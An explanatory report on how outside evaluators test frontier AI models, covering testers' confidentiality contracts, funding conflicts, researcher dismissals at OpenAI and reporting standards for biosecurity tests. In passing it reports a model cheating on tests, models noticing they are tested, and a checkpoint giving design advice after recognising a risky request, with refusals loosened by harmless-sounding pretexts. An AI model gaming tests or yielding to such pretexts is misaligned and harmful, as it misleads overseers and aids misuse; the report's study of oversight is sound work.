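In November 2025 OpenAI published clauses from its contracts with outside testers, who also sign non-disclosure agreements. Testers may use their work for non-commercial research and publication only if they reveal none of OpenAI's confidential information and OpenAI approves the text in writing first. Confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models and anything the tester discovers by using them. A tester's results are therefore confidential by default, and so are the terms of its contract.

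A model counts as unreleased if the public doesn't have it on the day the tester wants to publish. Suppose an evaluator tests a production version and a helpful-only version in April, and OpenAI releases the production version in May. The results for the production version are then no longer confidential on this ground, though the text still needs approval. OpenAI will never release the helpful-only version, so the results for that version, which reveal the most about the model's abilities, stay confidential until OpenAI permits publication.

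Another clause ends most confidentiality duties after two years, except those covering trade secrets, and allows disclosures that a law or court requires. This clause uses different names for the parties, so it probably comes from a different contract, and some testers may not have a two-year limit.

OpenAI says it reviews reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The published clauses don't limit it to those two grounds, so a tester has to trust the company not to refuse approval because a result is embarrassing.

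### AEF-1 and unfavourable findings

AEF-1, the voluntary standard that also covers testing time, is stricter. SecureBio helped write it as a member of the AI Evaluator Forum and has published its rules for applying it. The table compares SecureBio's rules with OpenAI's clauses and with the terms, quoted by Zvi, that Apollo Research agreed to for its embedded assessment at OpenAI.

| | OpenAI's contract clauses (2025) | SecureBio's rules under AEF-1 | Apollo's terms at OpenAI (2026) |
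|---|---|---|---|
| Before publication | OpenAI must approve the text in writing | The developer sees the report and can point out confidential business information | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information |
| Unfavourable findings | No specific protection | The developer cannot remove them | OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Effect of redactions | Not mentioned | SecureBio states whether they materially affect its conclusions | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

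An evaluator can sign OpenAI's contract and follow AEF-1 as long as OpenAI approves its reports. The two conflict if OpenAI treats a damaging result as confidential or withholds approval. Only the contract is then legally binding, since AEF-1 is just a promise by the evaluator. The evaluator could try to announce that it had tested the model and couldn't report the findings, but even that might need OpenAI's consent.

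SecureBio reduces the risk by writing its own reports instead of relying on the developer's summary, and by publishing corrections. METR tells readers about its non-disclosure agreements and describes the access it had. OpenAI lists METR's GPT-5 report among those that OpenAI reviewed before publication.

OpenAI has allowed some unflattering findings to be published, including METR's on cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol and SecureBio's on missing refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra. However, the public may never hear of a report that a developer blocks, so these examples can't show how often developers block reports.

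Apollo's terms are better because they settle the question before the test. However, they also bar Apollo from publishing information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Transluce has less freedom because, according to Zvi, it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

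Developers can also ask for a delay. According to Constantin, OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before the findings are published. A delay is reasonable for a new way around a model's safeguards, which criminals could use the day it is published. One is harder to justify for a finding that a model cheats on tests, because publishing it gives nobody a new means of attack. If the delay lasts past the model's release, customers have to decide whether to trust the model without knowing what the assessors found.

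### Money and other ties

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in fees or free use of its models, and says no payment depends on the result. Some assessors decline. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs, accepts nothing from others, and refuses any funding that depends on its findings. METR took no payment from OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face break-in, according to CNBC (2026).

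METR relies on donors instead. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. It received $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, though the figures aren't strictly comparable because donors may spread their commitments over several years. METR still has fewer than 50 full-time employees, while the companies it tests have thousands.

A ban on payment that depends on the results stops a developer from buying a particular answer, but an evaluator that wants to be hired again still has a reason not to upset the developer. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor with an unfavourable report has to ask, "Is my business going to dry up?" Refusing payment only partly solves this problem, because METR still needs access to OpenAI's next model even though it doesn't need OpenAI's money.

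Accenture and Anthropic have a multibillion-dollar partnership, so Accenture has more to lose than its evaluation fee. Anthropic replies that the work is urgent and that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. In the long term, it wants the funding to come from pooled or government sources.

Some ties involve no payment. METR's founder used to work at OpenAI, and in such a small field an evaluator may share an office with a developer's staff, or have friends or a spouse among them. Readers can't discover this, so the evaluator has to disclose it. An evaluator can also be a takeover target. Zvi cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. OpenAI's rules for its embedded assessors cover conflict disclosures and "cool off periods", which are presumably meant to stop people moving straight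 from one side to the other.

Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a shared AI Assessment Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help start. An evaluator would then no longer depend on payment from the company it was testing. But the Forum is the companies' own industry body, so the fund would need managers the companies couldn't appoint or dismiss.

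Fathom, a policy non-profit, wants governments to license private evaluators, which it calls independent verification organisations. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators that depend on the large laboratories for revenue might end up "rubber-stamping" their work. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, includes such organisations. In September, California's governor signed two related bills, one creating a framework for these organisations and the other creating a state registry of AI auditors. Licensing lets a government withdraw a careless evaluator's licence, but it doesn't determine who pays for the evaluations.

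### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on what a developer's employees are willing to tell them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also been involved in it.

KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes the researchers' posts about their dismissals. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, without giving details, that it had fired him over how he communicated with METR. Balesni said the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Wang said OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had needed the access for earlier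 work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it. All three believe that OpenAI punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outsiders.

OpenAI says it doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns. It says the three researchers it fired broke clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and that their misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It spoke of a "significant breach of trust", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). METR declined to comment.

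Outsiders can't check either account because OpenAI hasn't said publicly what each person did. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Zvi is sceptical of the company but accepts it may have legal and ethical reasons for keeping the details private. The three researchers had sent OpenAI a letter asking it to keep its promise on embedded auditors, preserve its ability to monitor models' reasoning, and set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations.

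The agreements OpenAI announced on 16 November partly answered the letter. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it has a process for giving assessors statements about things they learn informally.

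Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. Korbak calls the programme a quiet retreat from Altman's promise of employee-like access. The rules are at least clearer than those the three researchers complained about, but an employee could report something awkward only with OpenAI's knowledge. A report based on interviews should therefore say who chose the people interviewed. In late November Zvi still left open whether the dismissals were justified.

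### What the standards ask for

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities. Staff of METR and SecureBio helped write it. Its 28 criteria cover the threat, how the test was built and scored, elicitation, the model's results, a comparison with people, and the interpretation. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic graders, so most tests don't have to meet all 28.

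The July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science covers automated tests in any field. The Network asks evaluators to report full records of the model version and settings, and any remarks in which the model shows that it recognises the test. It also recommends preregistration, in which the evaluator decides on its experiments and drafts its report before it receives the model.

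The network particularly warns against adjusting prompts on the same questions that produce the final score. If an evaluator tries 20 prompts and reports the best score, that score will be partly due to luck. The guidance suggests using 70–80% of the questions for adjustments and keeping 20–30% for the final score, which makes the results of small tests less precise. Using only a quarter of SecureBio's 322 virology questions (about 80) for the final score, with one attempt at each, would double the standard error of a score near 50% from 2.8 to 5.6 percentage points.

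The guidance does not cover agent tests or the interpretation of results, which are among the hardest parts of testing for dangerous capabilities. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* helps a little with interpretation. It asks evaluators to explain why they developed a test, which risks or opportunities it concerns, and which contexts the results apply to.

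A proposal for auditing frontier developers defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) based on the depth of the audit. AAL-1 is a time-limited audit of a system, while AAL-4 is continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. These audits use non-public information to check a developer's safety and security claims, so a week of querying a model through an endpoint would probably reach AAL-1 at most.

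### What developers' own reports leave out

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria compared, 16 were met fully or partly by at least one report for at least one test, and eight of those were met fully. No report met any of the remaining seven, even partly.

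The reports met far fewer criteria for individual tests than across all their tests combined. The Opus 4 report met 11 of 23 criteria at least partly for its best-documented test, and the Gemini report met no more than 5 of 19 for any test. All three reports included a version of SecureBio's virology test, but only the Gemini report gave labelled confidence intervals, and only the other two gave human experts' scores.

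OpenAI's o3 report left out an important explanation of how the format of its virology test might affect the result. OpenAI used a version with one correct option per question, on which o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio recommends a harder version in which the model has to select every correct option. When SecureBio ran that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, an improvement that the easier version hadn't shown. In OpenAI's defence, SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report.

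None of the reports gave an example question, fully described how the developer drew out the model's ability, or specified concretely what results would have changed its conclusion. Readers couldn't tell whether one of Anthropic's private tests, a set of 33 questions on biological weapons, required the model to recall facts or plan a project. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing one question with the dangerous details removed.

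Developers published these reports before STREAM existed, so they could not have followed it. Reed and colleagues also helped to write STREAM. They chose three companies that were already unusually open about such tests, so their count is probably too favourable to the industry as a whole in spring 2025, and it is weak evidence about reports from late 2026.

### A checklist applied to SecureBio's GPT-5.5 report

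The checklist below combines the main points of these standards. Its last column applies them to SecureBio's 2026 report on GPT-5.5.

| Item | What a good report states | SecureBio on GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Version tested | Which checkpoint, and how it relates to the released model | Two pre-release checkpoints; the report says which one took each set of questions, but doesn't compare either with the released model |
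| Safeguards | Which were on, and how often the model refused | Biological filter off, the model's own refusals still present; refusal rates given |
| Time | Dates of access, and what there was no time for | 2 to 9 April; no statement of how the short window affected the results |
| Harness | The software and tools around the model | Inspect with a ReAct agent; tools listed |
| Budget | Reasoning effort, number of attempts and token limits | Extra-high effort for the question tests; usually 10 or more attempts; no token limits |
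| Uncertainty | Error margins, and what they measure | Margins for the question tests, but no definition of them |
| Transcripts read | How many, by whom, and what they found | Some reviewed, with examples; no count and nothing about test awareness |
| Conflicts | Funding, free model use and personal ties | No statement |
| Limits on publication | Who reviewed the text and what they removed | Hazardous details visibly removed; nothing about a review by OpenAI |

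SecureBio's GPT-5.5 report has no funding statement, so readers can't tell from it whether OpenAI paid for the work. SecureBio has since published rules that require it to disclose funding in every public report, so the omission may only mean that it hadn't yet adopted this practice.

The comparison with humans also needs careful reading. SecureBio places the model in the 100th percentile on World-Class Bio, its test of very rare expert knowledge, and says that it beat every specialist. The chart's caption mentions one specialist who did better but answered only two questions. That score is little evidence against the model, but it shows that "every specialist" includes people who answered very few questions. The report would be more informative if it said how many questions each person answered.

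The report gives good evidence that the later checkpoint had expert-level knowledge of practical laboratory biology. The checkpoint scored 56.2% on questions about standard molecular biology methods and 64.7% on questions about work with especially dangerous human pathogens, and it refused almost none of them. The report doesn't state the token limits, but this matters little here because a higher limit could hardly have made the model look less knowledgeable.

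They matter more for the agent tests. The model did well on the three tasks that included DNA-screening evasion, but set no record on any of them. A larger token budget might have raised its scores, so these results are only a lower bound on what the model could do. The model often refused on the protein-design tasks, so those results are even weaker evidence of its ability.

The evidence on safeguards is weaker. The three biologists who questioned the model found its refusals relatively robust, but harmless-sounding explanations sometimes weakened them. In one case the earlier checkpoint recognised the risk in a request and still gave specific design advice. SecureBio also did not search systematically for ways around the safeguards. Even apart from the missing filter, then, readers can't judge from the findings how well the released product would have resisted a determined user.

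SecureBio concludes that the model's potential to help experts with sophisticated planning "remains a critical biosecurity consideration". This is a reasonable judgement about a knowledgeable model with safeguards of uncertain strength. But SecureBio doesn't say what scores would have led to a more reassuring conclusion, and it didn't compare experts who used the model with experts who didn't. A company or government could use its report to justify stronger safeguards or further tests, but not to estimate how much more likely the model makes an attack.
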